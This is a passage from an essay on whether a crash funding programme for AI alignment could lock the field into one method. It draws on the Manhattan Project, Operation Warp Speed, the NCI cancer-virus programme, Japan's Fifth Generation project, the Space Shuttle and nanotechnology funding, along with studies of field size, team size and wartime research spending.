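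Continuing work on a second design cost little by the project's standards. All the work at Los Alamos cost $74 million by the end of 1945, according to Brookings, or about 4% of the project's total, and Neddermeyer's early tests were a small part of that. His results were poor enough that a manager short of money could reasonably have stopped the tests in 1943. The tests became valuable because von Neumann saw how to improve the method and Oppenheimer was willing to move people to it before the gun design had failed.

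The switch was also unusually easy to justify because the neutron measurements were indisputable. Parsons and his staff had spent more than a year on the gun, and if the evidence had been ambiguous, they would have had good reason to ask for another six months.

### What happened to the centrifuge

The project was less successful at preserving the centrifuge. The United States kept enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion for decades after the war, while engineers abroad developed reliable centrifuges, which use far less electricity and eventually became the world standard.

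Groves probably made the right decision in 1942, because he wanted a bomb in time for the war and the test centrifuges kept shaking themselves to pieces. Work on the centrifuge may not have stopped at once. Gosling describes it as cancelled, but Bush reported that it was cut back to "limited scientific research". Either way, the project built no centrifuge plant, while engineers solved the barrier problem at the K-25 diffusion plant because Groves had ordered an all-out effort to do so. By 1945 the government had spent half a billion dollars on that plant and had people who knew how to run it, so a centrifuge that was only slightly better would not have been worth switching to.

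That does not fully explain why the Americans took so long. The Soviet Union had also built diffusion plants, but it moved to centrifuges much sooner. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, the American choice began as a second-degree error, since nobody in 1942 could have known how good centrifuges would become. It looked more like a third-degree error once other countries were running centrifuges, although judging that properly would require comparing the savings in electricity with the cost of developing and building new plants.

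The Manhattan Project therefore lends some support to the fear of lock-in. It kept enough methods going to reach its goal of a bomb by 1945, but it had no reason to preserve a method that might be the best one in 1965.

### Warp Speed's vaccines

Operation Warp Speed began on 15 May 2020 as a partnership between the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense. It aimed to produce 300 million doses of Covid vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. Officials chose four platforms (methods of making vaccines that companies can reuse for different diseases) and planned to back two vaccines on each. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by Congress's auditors, lists the six vaccines they announced.

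| Platform | What the injection contains | Companies | Progress by the end of January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger RNA (mRNA) | Genetic instructions for making a protein from the virus | Pfizer/BioNTech and Moderna | Both authorised in December 2020 |
| Non-replicating viral vector | A harmless virus carrying similar instructions | Janssen and AstraZeneca | Both in final-stage trials |
| Protein with an adjuvant | The protein itself and a substance that strengthens the immune response | Novavax and Sanofi/GSK | Novavax in final-stage trials, Sanofi/GSK not yet |
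| Replicating viral vector | A weakened virus that can still multiply | None | No candidate |

Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief adviser, said in the Milken Institute's *Conversations with Mike Milken* (2020) that the pairs were a hedge against failure, delay and poor execution. A second company helps most with the last two. A good platform can still produce a late vaccine if the company using it mismanages its trials or cannot get its factory working, and officials might blame the platform if no other company is using it. That is roughly what happened to the sodium-graphite reactor after its single plant failed in Nebraska. A second company doesn't help if the platform itself doesn't work, so Slaoui also needed several platforms.

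The portfolio was narrower than it looked. To qualify, a vaccine had to be able to enter large trials by November 2020, and its maker had to show it could produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. These rules excluded promising vaccines that would take longer to develop. All six vaccines also trained the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, the spike protein. If that had been a bad target, they would probably all have failed. A set of alignment projects could have the same weakness if they used different techniques but all assumed, for example, that a model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

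### The trials and the bill

General Gustave Perna, the programme's chief operating officer, told a Senate committee that the government had saved time by paying for factories, raw materials and staff while the vaccines were still in early tests (Perna 2021, *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*). A company would normally wait for approval, because otherwise it might have to throw away everything it had made. The government took over that risk, and shipments began within 24 hours of each authorisation.

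The programme kept the large trials. Each was planned for 30,000 to 50,000 people, and the companies agreed to measure the same outcomes and share their data so officials could compare the vaccines. The first two vaccines were about 95% effective. In two groups of equal size, that means about 5 cases among vaccinated people for every 100 among the unvaccinated. The trials had followed the typical volunteer for only about two months, so they provided little evidence about how long protection would last.

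The funding was far larger than any alignment budget. By the end of 2020, the two departments had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines, according to GAO. Perna put contracts at more than $31 billion by late February 2021, including those for treatments.

Production fell behind schedule. By 31 January the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about 32% of the 200 million due by the end of March. One of the four platforms had produced no candidate, and Sanofi and GSK had yet to begin a final-stage trial. American regulators later authorised the Janssen and Novavax vaccines, but never AstraZeneca's or Sanofi's. With six vaccines under way, the programme still delivered two in less than a year.

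The winners used mRNA, a platform that had never produced a licensed vaccine, while the protein platform had already produced vaccines against hepatitis B and other diseases. An official who could fund only one platform might well have chosen the proven one, and would then have had nothing to distribute in January 2021. Still, mRNA had research behind it, and Slaoui credited more than ten years of earlier work on platforms. Like Abelson's columns, the platforms were ready for an emergency programme because someone else had already paid to develop them.

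### The turn against mRNA

mRNA vaccines did not keep a secure place in American policy despite their success. On 1 May 2025 HHS (2025) announced Generation Gold Standard, a programme to develop influenza and coronavirus vaccines from whole viruses made non-infectious with a chemical. The National Institutes of Health had developed the platform, which the government owned. HHS planned to start trials of universal flu vaccines in 2026 and hoped for approval in 2029. The programme had a budget of $500 million, according to *HHS launches $500m universal vaccines initiative* (Philpott, 2025).

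The same month, HHS revoked a contract of nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. In August HHS began winding down another 22 mRNA projects, worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the data showed that mRNA vaccines did not effectively protect against infections like Covid and flu. He said the money would go to safer and broader platforms. Anti-vaccine activists had been pressing for a change for months, according to The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025). Donald Trump had called the vaccines a "modern-day miracle" during the pandemic.

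Kennedy was partly right. The 2020 trials tested protection against early strains over a couple of months, so they can't show how well mRNA works against later ones. But that is a reason to compare platforms again, measuring the same outcomes in enough volunteers. HHS instead committed half a billion dollars to one platform whose leading candidate was still in trials, which was less careful than Warp Speed had been during a pandemic.

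The episode is mixed evidence on lock-in. A government that can drop its crash programme's winner within five years is hardly stuck with it, but a later government can also narrow the range of methods that an earlier one supported. The damage to mRNA was limited because HHS left some projects alone and because the technology had other customers. *Flu-Covid combo vax & monthly update of nextgen Covid vax news* (Bastian, 2026) reports that Moderna has since won European approval for the first combined flu and Covid vaccine. An alignment method that depended on one government's grants would have had no other source of funding.

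### Why these programmes could keep rivals going

Both programmes had an independent test of whether a method worked, which researchers call ground truth. Groves could weigh the uranium-235 a plant produced, and Slaoui could count the people who fell ill. This made it easier for people to give up their own ideas. The chemical company DuPont, which built the plutonium plants, first wanted to cool its reactors with helium. Its engineer Crawford Greenewalt compared that design with the Chicago scientists' water-cooled one, found the helium design harder to build and run, and reluctantly chose water cooling.

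The Manhattan Project could also afford duplication. It spent just over $1 billion, more than half its budget, on three plants that all served to enrich uranium. DuPont built spare capacity into the first Hanford reactor, installing many more fuel tubes than the design required, over the objections of scientists who thought the company too cautious. In September 1944 the reactor kept shutting down because one of its waste products was absorbing neutrons, and the operators got it working by loading fuel into the spare tubes. A manager with a tight budget would probably have cut both the extra tubes and the extra plants.

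Finally, managers were free to stop work that was going badly. Groves had the President's support and almost complete secrecy, so he could cancel the centrifuge without a fight in Congress. DuPont had little reason to defend a failing method, because it was paid only its costs plus one dollar and had promised to leave bomb work after the war. Lawrence, by contrast, believed in his own machines and argued for them at every opportunity. Fortunately they worked, but Y-12, the plant that housed them, cost nearly 48 times the first estimate.

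A civilian programme for AI safety would have less secrecy and probably more people like Lawrence. It would also need some protection from its top officials, who could stop a promising project as quickly as a failing one.

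## When have urgent programmes narrowed a field?

The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed backed several methods at once, but governments have also built large programmes around a single idea. The United States spent 14 years looking for viruses that cause human cancer, Japan tried to design computers around logical inference, and NASA planned to launch almost everything on the Space Shuttle. The American nanotechnology programme is a less obvious case, because critics complain that it funded nearly everything except the idea that inspired it.

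A programme's managers may be unable to abandon the approach they chose, which wastes the programme's money. It is much worse if everyone else in the field also becomes unable to abandon it, because then nobody is left to correct the mistake.

### The search for a cancer virus

In 1964 the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) started the Special Virus Leukemia Program, later widened into the Special Virus Cancer Program. Its managers bet that viruses cause human cancers and that a vaccine could therefore prevent them. By the late 1970s the NCI had spent more than $6.5 billion on the effort in 2017 dollars, according to MIT News' *In cancer research, a winding road to discovery*. That is more than the Human Genome Project later cost.

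The idea that viruses cause cancer had a respectable history. In 1911 Peyton Rous gave healthy chickens cancer using tumour extracts filtered to remove all cells. Few cancer researchers took much interest until 1953, when others confirmed Ludwik Gross's finding that a virus caused leukaemia in mice. Within a few years scientists had found several more animal tumour viruses, including one that produced 23 types of tumour in hamsters, as the former NCI director Carl Baker recalls in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*. The polio vaccine had also arrived sooner than most experts expected, and many virologists who had worked on polio needed a new problem.

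But nobody had shown that a virus caused any human cancer, and the standard proof would have required infecting people. Robin Scheffler, a historian at MIT, searched scientific papers, annual reports and congressional testimony for the discovery that had persuaded people to spend so much, and told the Cancer History Project that there wasn't one. For every scientist who supported the idea, several prominent ones doubted it.

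Baker argued that cancer was too urgent for the institute to wait for scientists to agree. He liked to tell meetings how many people had died of it in the past few minutes. His staff borrowed planning methods from the military and NASA, and prepared for every stage from finding the virus to mass-producing the vaccine. Warp Speed's officials also prepared for production early, paying for factories before the vaccine trials had finished, but they already knew which virus they were fighting.

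President Nixon's War on Cancer, which began with an act of Congress in 1971, greatly increased research funding. Federal spending on cancer research rose from $180 million in 1970 to an expected $589 million in 1974, according to figures in The Cancer Letter. The National Cancer Institute also gained more freedom to use contracts, which let the government specify the work it wants, whereas grants fund research that scientists propose themselves.

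### The Zinder review

Other scientists complained so much about the programme that in 1973 the institute's advisory board asked Norton Zinder and eight colleagues to review it. According to The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants*, they found that most of the people who reviewed contracts held generous contracts themselves, and until June 1973 often sat on the committee that reviewed their own. Renewal was almost automatic, and Zinder's group blamed this for some of the poor research.

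The programme was distributing $42 million a year through 131 contracts, an average of about $320,000 each. The institute's other virology grants came to $7 million for about 100 projects, an average of about $70,000 each. The programme also produced standardised viruses, cells and chemicals, which some highly qualified scientists could not get because they did not belong to it. Researchers therefore had a reason to join even if they disliked its approach.

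Zinder's committee thought viruses probably caused some human cancers and considered the spending appropriate. But it wanted the institute to phase out every existing contract over three years and let anyone compete for the money, with review panels made up mostly of outside scientists.

The programme's managers disputed much of this in a reply republished by the Cancer History Project (1974). They said that 14 reviewers voted on each project by secret ballot, and that the contracts supported 2,290 people, whose work had led to 1,183 publications in a year. A secret ballot offers little protection when many of the voters hold similar contracts, and a count of publications doesn't show whether the money would have done more good elsewhere. But the managers did agree to set up an advisory committee of outsiders and a new review committee with outsiders in the majority at each meeting.

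The review shows how a programme can entrench its approach without anyone suppressing the alternatives. The contractors were obvious choices as reviewers because they knew the subject, and they naturally thought that work like theirs deserved more money. The problem came to light because the advisory board could appoint people from outside, but even then it took about nine years.

### What the virus programme displaced

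In an article republished by Bunk, Scheffler argues that work on vaccines took time away from the environmental and behavioural causes of cancer. Tobacco companies promoted viral theories because they distracted from smoking. Scheffler suggests that regulating tobacco would have saved lives sooner. That is very likely true, but it doesn't show that the virus programme prevented regulation. The companies had other ways to resist it, and the evidence against smoking did not depend on NCI contracts.

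The programme's size also limits how much other research it could have displaced. Its $42 million was about a tenth of the institute's budget, and the National Library of Medicine describes cancer virology as modestly funded compared with chemotherapy. Critics said the programme was draining money and talent from basic research, but according to The Cancer Letter's 1976 article *Virus Cancer Program Includes "Some of the Best Basic Research Anywhere"*, funds for basic research had also grown dramatically. When a budget triples in four years, a favoured approach can expand without cuts to the others. Trained people are harder to add that quickly, so the critics' claim about talent is more plausible than their claim about money.

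The programme did dominate cancer virology, as the comparison between contracts and grants shows. A virologist who disagreed with its direction had far fewer places to apply for funding than a cancer researcher who didn't work on viruses.

### From viruses to cancer genes

The vaccine did not arrive on schedule. In 1975 the programme expected trials within a few years, according to The Cancer Letter's *Anticancer Vaccine Trials Due in Three-Four Years*. Soon afterwards Maurice Hilleman, a vaccine developer at Merck, warned the programme's contractors that progress would take decades, because a cancer might appear 50 years after the infection that caused it. By 1978 the War on Cancer was known as a "medical Vietnam", and the government disbanded the virus effort.

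Yet it had helped pay for one of the most important discoveries in cancer research. Dominique Stehelin, Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and colleagues studied a virus that causes tumours in chickens. They looked in healthy chickens for a match to the part of the virus's genetic material that turns cells cancerous. They found one, and similar sequences in other birds. The more distantly related the bird was to chickens, the more its sequence differed. An old bird gene would show this pattern, so the virus must have picked the gene up from a bird.

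This reversed the programme's assumption. A virus could cause cancer by carrying an altered copy of a gene that animals already have, so something else, such as a chemical, might make the same gene dangerous without a virus. Biologists call such cancer-causing genes oncogenes. In his Nobel lecture, Varmus said that retroviruses, the family that includes the chicken virus, had led researchers to more than forty normal genes with the potential to cause cancer. Vogt (2026) writes in *Cancer Genes* that some of them became the basis of successful drugs.

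Scholars disagree about how much credit the programme deserves. Scheffler and Aviles (2022), in *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory*, argue that its organisation led directly to the oncogene theory, which overturned the programme's premise. The laboratories and materials built for the vaccine search were also useful for studying genes, and later HIV. Abir-Am (2020), in *Robin W. Scheffler, A Contagious Cause*, a review of Scheffler's book, points out that the money might have gone to better approaches, and that the case for the programme rests mainly on oncogenes. Scheffler probably has the better evidence on whether the programme made a real contribution, but neither side can say when scientists would have found oncogenes without the programme.

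The original bet was also partly right. About one cancer in six has a viral origin, and vaccines against hepatitis B and human papillomavirus now prevent some of these cancers. But the programme's advisers did not always recognise a good lead. When the NCI's new director gathered leading scientists in 1978, the virologist David Baltimore questioned whether a hepatitis B vaccine was feasible before anyone understood how the infection caused liver cancer. Baruch Blumberg, who had discovered the virus, replied that people had often made vaccines without such knowledge. According to Scheffler, Baltimore ended the argument by saying that preventing liver cancer in Africa would not satisfy their mandate to deal with cancer at home. A hepatitis B vaccine followed anyway and became one of virology's most valuable contributions to preventing cancer.

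The virus programme therefore had trouble giving up its own hypothesis, but it never locked cancer research as a whole into it. Doctors went on testing drugs and surgery, and some of the programme's own contractors found a better explanation for cancer. The contractors could do this partly because the programme paid for basic research as well as vaccines, even though basic research was harder to justify to Congress.

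### Japan's logic machines

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer project in 1982. The ministry wanted Japan to lead the computer industry and to answer the accusation that the country lived off others' ideas. The project cost 54.15 billion yen (about $417 million) over ten years and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993).

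The project was a bet on logic programming. In a logic language, the programmer gives the computer facts and rules from which it draws conclusions, whereas most languages require the programmer to write out the steps. For example, the computer can work out that Anna is Carl's grandmother from the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. The project's leaders regarded this kind of inference as the core of future computing, as their statement *Aim of the Project* explains. They also designed special machines with many processors working in parallel, because a computer can often check many rules at once.

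The project could succeed only if logic programming was a good way to handle knowledge and special machines could run it much better than ordinary ones. The project built five parallel inference machines, but ordinary commercial computers generally soon outperformed them, according to Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia. The engineers moved from a parallel version of the language Prolog to languages designed for many processes running at once, but these were still logic languages, so the project remained committed to logic programming.

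Gaines recalled in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* that the Japanese plan came as a shock and that Western research quickly reoriented to match it. A government can evidently narrow research abroad just by making its rivals afraid of falling behind. If Western companies had also rebuilt their products around logic programming, the project's failure would have been far more expensive.

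They had little reason to. Businesses were buying ordinary computers in large numbers, and their payments financed the next generation of chips. In terms of Arthur's model, Japan bought a small head start for one technology while millions of unsubsidised customers were adding to its rival's lead. A special machine also had to beat the ordinary computers on sale when it was finished, which were much faster than those on sale when its designers started. Anyone could check which was faster by running the same program on both.

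The project's software was easy to move to other machines. KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat* reports that the project's managers gave the software away and adapted its main language, KL1, to run on ordinary Unix computers. The institute that ran the project closed in March 1995. Researchers could therefore stay interested in logic programming without keeping the special hardware, although some warned as the project ended that the software would fall out of use without the institute's support.

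It is hard to identify anything the project crowded out for long. Its engineers might have done more useful work in those ten years, but they kept the training it gave them. Thayer Watkins, summarising a New York Times report from June 1992, says the project trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of people in advanced computer science. That figure presumably includes people at the companies involved. The same report describes a Japanese system for high-definition television that was reaching the market after two decades of work, at a time when some engineers expected digital technology to make it obsolete.

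Alignment researchers could not rely on customers to sustain an approach that a government programme neglected. Computer buyers kept buying the alternative to Japan's machines because they wanted faster computers and could tell when they had got one. Companies will pay for alignment methods that make today's products more useful, but few customers will pay for a method whose main benefit is that it would still work on a system nobody has built yet.

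### One launcher for everything

NASA began designing the Space Shuttle in the early 1970s, originally to carry people and supplies to and from a space station. To justify the cost, its supporters also assigned it military, scientific and commercial satellites to launch, according to *Access to Space* (1993). For a time, the United States planned to use the shuttle for all its space missions, according to The Planetary Society's *Space Shuttle, the World's First Reusable Spacecraft*.

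A reusable vehicle is cheaper per flight if it flies often, because more flights share the cost of developing it and maintaining its staff and buildings. Planners therefore had a reason to put every payload on the shuttle, even those an ordinary rocket could launch. This is a kind of increasing returns, and it made rival rockets look like a threat to the programme's finances.

Estimates of the cost of a shuttle flight vary widely depending on what they include. The Congressional Budget Office's *Setting Space Transportation Policy for the 1990's* (1986) assumed a marginal cost of $65 million for each additional flight, or about $130 million in 2010 dollars. Michigan Public (2011) reported that the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. put the cost of the whole programme at about $200 billion in 2010 dollars. Discover counted 135 shuttle missions, so the average cost was about $1.5 billion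 per flight, more than eleven times the marginal cost.

The two figures are useful for different decisions. Once NASA had built the shuttles, $130 million might look like a bargain for launching one more satellite on a planned fleet. Someone deciding whether to build the shuttles should have considered the average of $1.5 billion. If NASA had flown twice as many missions, with each extra one costing $130 million, the average would have fallen to about $800 million, which would still have been very expensive.

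NASA could not fly the shuttle nearly as often as planned. Between late 1982 and January 1986, it flew about once every two months, according to NASA's history. The fastest turnaround of any shuttle was 54 days, and Astronomy's *Why did NASA retire the Space Shuttle?* calls the planned launch schedules essentially fantasy.

From late 1982 the government charged satellite owners so little that the subsidy averaged 50 to 75% of a flight's real cost, according to Resources. Manufacturers of conventional rockets could not compete at those prices, and their assembly lines virtually closed. Unlike a company that subsidises its early buyers, the government did not have to recover the money later, so it could keep undercutting cheaper rockets for as long as Congress allowed.

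The shuttle never quite became the only American launcher. It carried 29 satellites in its first few years of regular service, and conventional rockets carried another 29. By 1985 it had lost its planned monopoly on national security launches. In January 1986, the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. The remaining shuttles did not fly again for more than two years, and satellite owners who had given up conventional rockets had to wait.

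After the Challenger accident, officials took the shuttle out of most commercial work and returned to conventional rockets. They also gave up a nearly finished shuttle launch site in California. The manufacturers could still rebuild their rocket business because they had only recently cut it back. If the accident had happened fifteen years later, returning to rockets would have been much harder, because many of the engineers would have retired and the suppliers would have moved to other work.

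The United States relied on the shuttle much longer for astronauts than for satellites. The shuttle remained the only American vehicle that could take people into orbit until it retired in July 2011, and after that the United States had to buy seats on Russian rockets. Another kind of rocket could carry satellites, but a new vehicle for people would have required years of development and a great deal of money, and the shuttle's budget left less of both.

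The *Challenger* disaster was an unusually clear warning against relying on one vehicle, because most people could see the danger once the shuttle could not fly. But officials already had good reasons to reconsider before the accident, based on the shuttle's prices and flight schedule. An alignment programme should not depend on a comparable accident to find out that its method doesn't work.

### Nanotechnology without the machines

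The United States announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. The federal government put about $20.9 billion into it from 2001 to 2015, an average of $1.4 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. It had no deadline and each agency ran its own research, so it was not really a crash programme. It is relevant because the dispute over it is about who defines a field.

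The engineer Eric Drexler made nanotechnology famous in the 1980s by describing tiny machines that would build products molecule by molecule, which supporters call molecular manufacturing. The government used a much broader definition. The National Academies' *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002) explains that it covered research at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. A chemist improving a coating could easily qualify, and there were far more such chemists than people trying to build Drexler's machines.

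Drexler's supporters think that established scientists took over nanotechnology and spent the money his vision had raised on other work. The New Atlantis quotes members of Congress who spoke of building materials "atom by atom" while debating a nanotechnology bill in 2003. The article concludes that they clearly wanted some of the money to go to molecular manufacturing, but that virtually all of it went to "far more mundane nanoscale research".

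The speeches are weaker evidence than the article suggests. A politician can talk about building things atom by atom without having Drexler's machines in mind, and chemists also describe their work that way. The spending pattern is better evidence, but it doesn't show that anyone set out to exclude Drexler. Agencies would have produced much the same pattern by funding capable researchers whose proposals fitted the definition.

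Other scientists thought the original idea was unsound. The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that a machine could not pick up atoms and put them in any chosen place. To control a reaction, he said, it would have to hold many neighbouring atoms at once, and there would not be enough room for all the "fingers" this required. Atoms would also stick to the fingers and could not be released. Drexler replied that his designs did not use such fingers, and that living cells already contain machinery that assembles complicated molecules. Smalley answered that cells do this in water and can make only certain kinds of material.

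The initiative narrowed the field by leaving out Drexler's approach, which was little loss if Smalley was right that it would not work, but could have been a very large one if Drexler was right. The government could have paid for experiments on the disputed steps without settling the argument first. One per cent of the initiative's average budget, about $14 million a year, would have been enough to learn something without committing the whole field to Drexler's approach. The initiative was still running in 2022, when it described work on the material in N95 masks (National Nanotechnology Initiative, 2022). This research was useful but had little to do with the argument.

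Some people in AI safety cite nanotechnology as a reason to keep public funders, such as the National Science Foundation, out of alignment research. They fear that a large budget would attract researchers who describe their existing work as safety research, until the field's founders could no longer influence it. That is a real risk when safety research is loosely defined, but it is nearly the opposite of the fear that a director will put everything into one method. The nanotechnology money went to many approaches, and a rule that kept alignment funding close to the founders' original ideas could entrench those ideas.

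### What famous cases can't tell us

| Programme | Bet | Was the programme stuck? | Was the field stuck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Virus Cancer Program | Viruses cause human cancers | Partly, until 1978 | No |
| Fifth Generation | Logic programming on special machines | Yes, until 1992 | No |
| Space Shuttle | One reusable vehicle for all launches | Yes, until 1986 for most satellites and 2011 for astronauts | Partly, in the United States |
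| National Nanotechnology Initiative | Broad nanoscale research | It kept its broad definition | Disputed |

These four cases can't show how often urgent programmes narrow a field, because people remember them for how they turned out. Suppose governments run 100 such programmes and 10 do serious damage to rival approaches. If historians write about eight of those 10 but only nine of the other 90, eight of the 17 famous cases will be harmful, and a reader would put the risk at almost one in two instead of one in 10. The same selection bias applies to the Manhattan Project and Warp Speed, which are famous because they succeeded.

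Historians can also miss lock-in, because the most complete kind would leave little evidence. If a programme hired everyone who might have developed a rival method, there would be no rejected prototype and no angry director of a rival laboratory. Later researchers might regard the chosen method as the only one that could have worked.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the programme. Scheffler, who has studied the records closely, reasonably thinks that the link between retroviruses and cancer genes would probably have taken much longer to find if the NCI had not funded so much virology. But if the institute had given the same money to scientists outside the programme, they might have found oncogenes sooner, or found something else that is still undiscovered.

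Judgments of a programme can also change with time. In 1978 the virus programme looked like an expensive failure. By 1982 James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, was calling that an unfair misconception, and the programme's work on retroviruses soon helped scientists study AIDS. The Fifth Generation project trained engineers, a benefit that is missed if the project is judged only by its machines. Almost any programme that employs hundreds of scientists for a decade will produce some real benefits like these, so they don't show that its original choice was a good one.

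## What do large, fast and concentrated funds do to research?

Famous cases can't show how often large programmes narrow a field, so economists and sociologists have looked for patterns in millions of papers, patents and grants. Few of their studies examine actual crash programmes, and the main ones that do are about the Second World War, when a new American agency spent heavily and quickly on problems the armed forces wanted solved. The other studies measure things a crash programme might cause, such as a surge of new papers or the dominance of a few laboratories, so they provide only suggestive evidence about crash programmes.

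### Large fields

A crash programme would make alignment research a much bigger field. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) looked at how fields change as they grow, using about 90 million papers published in 241 subjects between 1960 and 2014. For each subject and year, they counted the new papers and checked which older papers the new ones cited.

The most-cited papers kept their ranks much longer in large fields than in small ones. Chu and Evans compared each year's ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers with the next year's, on a scale where 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. They estimated a score of 0.25 for fields publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for fields publishing 100,000. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000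 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

In a field with 1,000 papers a year, a paper that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1% typically took nine years to get there, compared with less than a year in the largest fields. This suggests that few ideas in the largest fields won people over gradually. Chu and Evans think that overloaded readers fall back on papers they already know, so authors present new work as an extension of those papers. New ideas may also arrive so quickly that none holds people's attention long enough to spread.

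But fields get older as they get larger. A young field might try several directions, settle on a productive one and then grow because it had settled. Chu and Evans found that size mattered even after they allowed for the passage of time, but they acknowledge in their supplement that they could not rule out this explanation. Stable citations don't necessarily mean stagnation either. One paper from 1976 has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, yet the field has kept advancing. The study is a reason to worry about flooding a field with papers, but alignment research would have to grow enormously to approach the size of electrical engineering.

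### Large teams and a disputed index

Large programmes often organise people into large teams. Wu, Wang and Evans studied more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017; final version in Nature, 2019). They found that small teams tended to start new lines of work, while large teams developed existing ones. Single-author papers were as likely as papers by teams of five to be among the most cited, but 72% more likely to be among the most disruptive.

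Their measure of disruption depends on what later researchers cite. If a paper replaces earlier work, later researchers should cite it without citing its references. If it only extends that work, they should cite both. The formula is

disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The score ranges from −1 to 1. If F is 10, B is 5 and R is 35, the score is (10 − 5)/(10 + 5 + 35), or 0.1.

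Now suppose the author had added some loosely relevant references. Other papers cite those references too, so R might rise to 85. Three of the ten papers in F might also cite one of the added references and move to B. The score would then fall to (7 − 8)/100, or −0.01, although the research is the same and the same 15 papers cite it.

This matters because larger teams cite more references, and reference lists have grown over time. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) report in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the average Nature article had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. When they analysed 7.8 million articles and allowed for the length of the reference list, the remaining effect of team size on the disruption index was tiny, and it became positive for teams of eight or more.

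Lin, Li and Wu (2025), one of whom worked on the original study, replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that this analysis counted citations for only five years, which is too short because people often recognise small teams' work late. They reproduced the positive effect with a five-year limit, but when they counted citations for ten years or more, the advantage of small teams returned, even after they controlled for the number of references.

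The latest study, Huang and Xie's *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026), reaches the opposite conclusion. They analysed 47 million papers, randomly deleting references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of single authors, then recalculated the disruption index. Larger teams now scored higher, whether Huang and Xie counted citations for two years, 30 years or without limit.

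They also devised an index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. The average score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested the index on six lists of recognised breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize-winning papers. Papers on these lists outranked ordinary ones 94 to 98% of the time on the new index, compared with 26 to 79% on the old one.

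The test is less decisive than it looks, because a paper that few people cite will usually score close to zero on the new index, which therefore partly measures fame. Prize-winning papers are famous, and large teams get more citations. Huang and Xie also warn that they have not shown that adding people makes a team more disruptive. Still, their work casts serious doubt on the original claim. It also weakens Chu and Evans's estimate, made with the old index, that the share of disruptive papers falls from 49% to 13% as a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 100,000. Chu and Evans's evidence about citation rankings doesn't depend on the old index.

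James Evans, who worked on both the team study and the field study, told UChicago News (*Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*) that funders should back many small and largely disconnected efforts. The evidence on team size no longer gives this advice much support, though it may be good for other reasons. Wu and colleagues found that small teams funded by major government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams. They suggested that reviewers might be cautious, that applicants might write cautious proposals to please them, or that a team might feel bound to a plan once it had funding. If so, a crash programme could divide its budget among hundreds of small groups and still get conventional work.

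### Wartime money

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Vannevar Bush ran during the Second World War, is the closest thing to a large sample of crash research. It signed more than 2,200 contracts, for radar, rockets, medicine and much else, and spent about $7.4 billion in today's dollars. The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat matched these contracts with patent records. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020) summarises their main results.

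By 1970, American patenting in the technologies the OSRD had supported was more than 50% higher than in Britain and France. Within the United States, patenting in the counties and technologies with the most OSRD money rose sharply during the war, fell back to its old level when the war ended, then rose sharply again and kept growing for decades. Counties with twice as many OSRD patents in the 1940s had 60 to 65% higher employment in communications and electronics manufacturing in the 1970s.

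The programme ended in the 1940s, but its choices seem to have influenced American technology for at least another 25 years. This is good evidence that a crash programme can change a country's research for a long time. It does not show that the OSRD chose badly, since radar and electronics were very valuable fields to be strong in.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the OSRD deliberately chose the strongest institutions, and the later growth mostly took place in counties that were ahead before the war, some of which would probably have pulled further ahead anyway. The government also kept paying for missiles and electronics during the Cold War. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, say they are still studying how much of the growth sustained itself and how much depended on this spending. This matters for lock-in because the government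 could have changed direction by moving the money if the growth needed continued grants, but moving it would have done much less if the growth sustained itself.

The OSRD's medical branch cost about $400 million in 2024 dollars, less than 1% of what the National Institutes of Health (NIH) now spends in a year. In *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, Gross and Sampat (2025) sorted the branch's 590 contracts by subject. They used 5.5 million scientific papers from 1930 to 1970 to compare the subjects it funded with those it didn't.

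| Subjects the programme funded | Largest gain in papers | Gain by 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Little research before the war | About 100%, in the early 1950s | About 60% |
| Much research before the war | About 40%, in 1946 | Under 20% |

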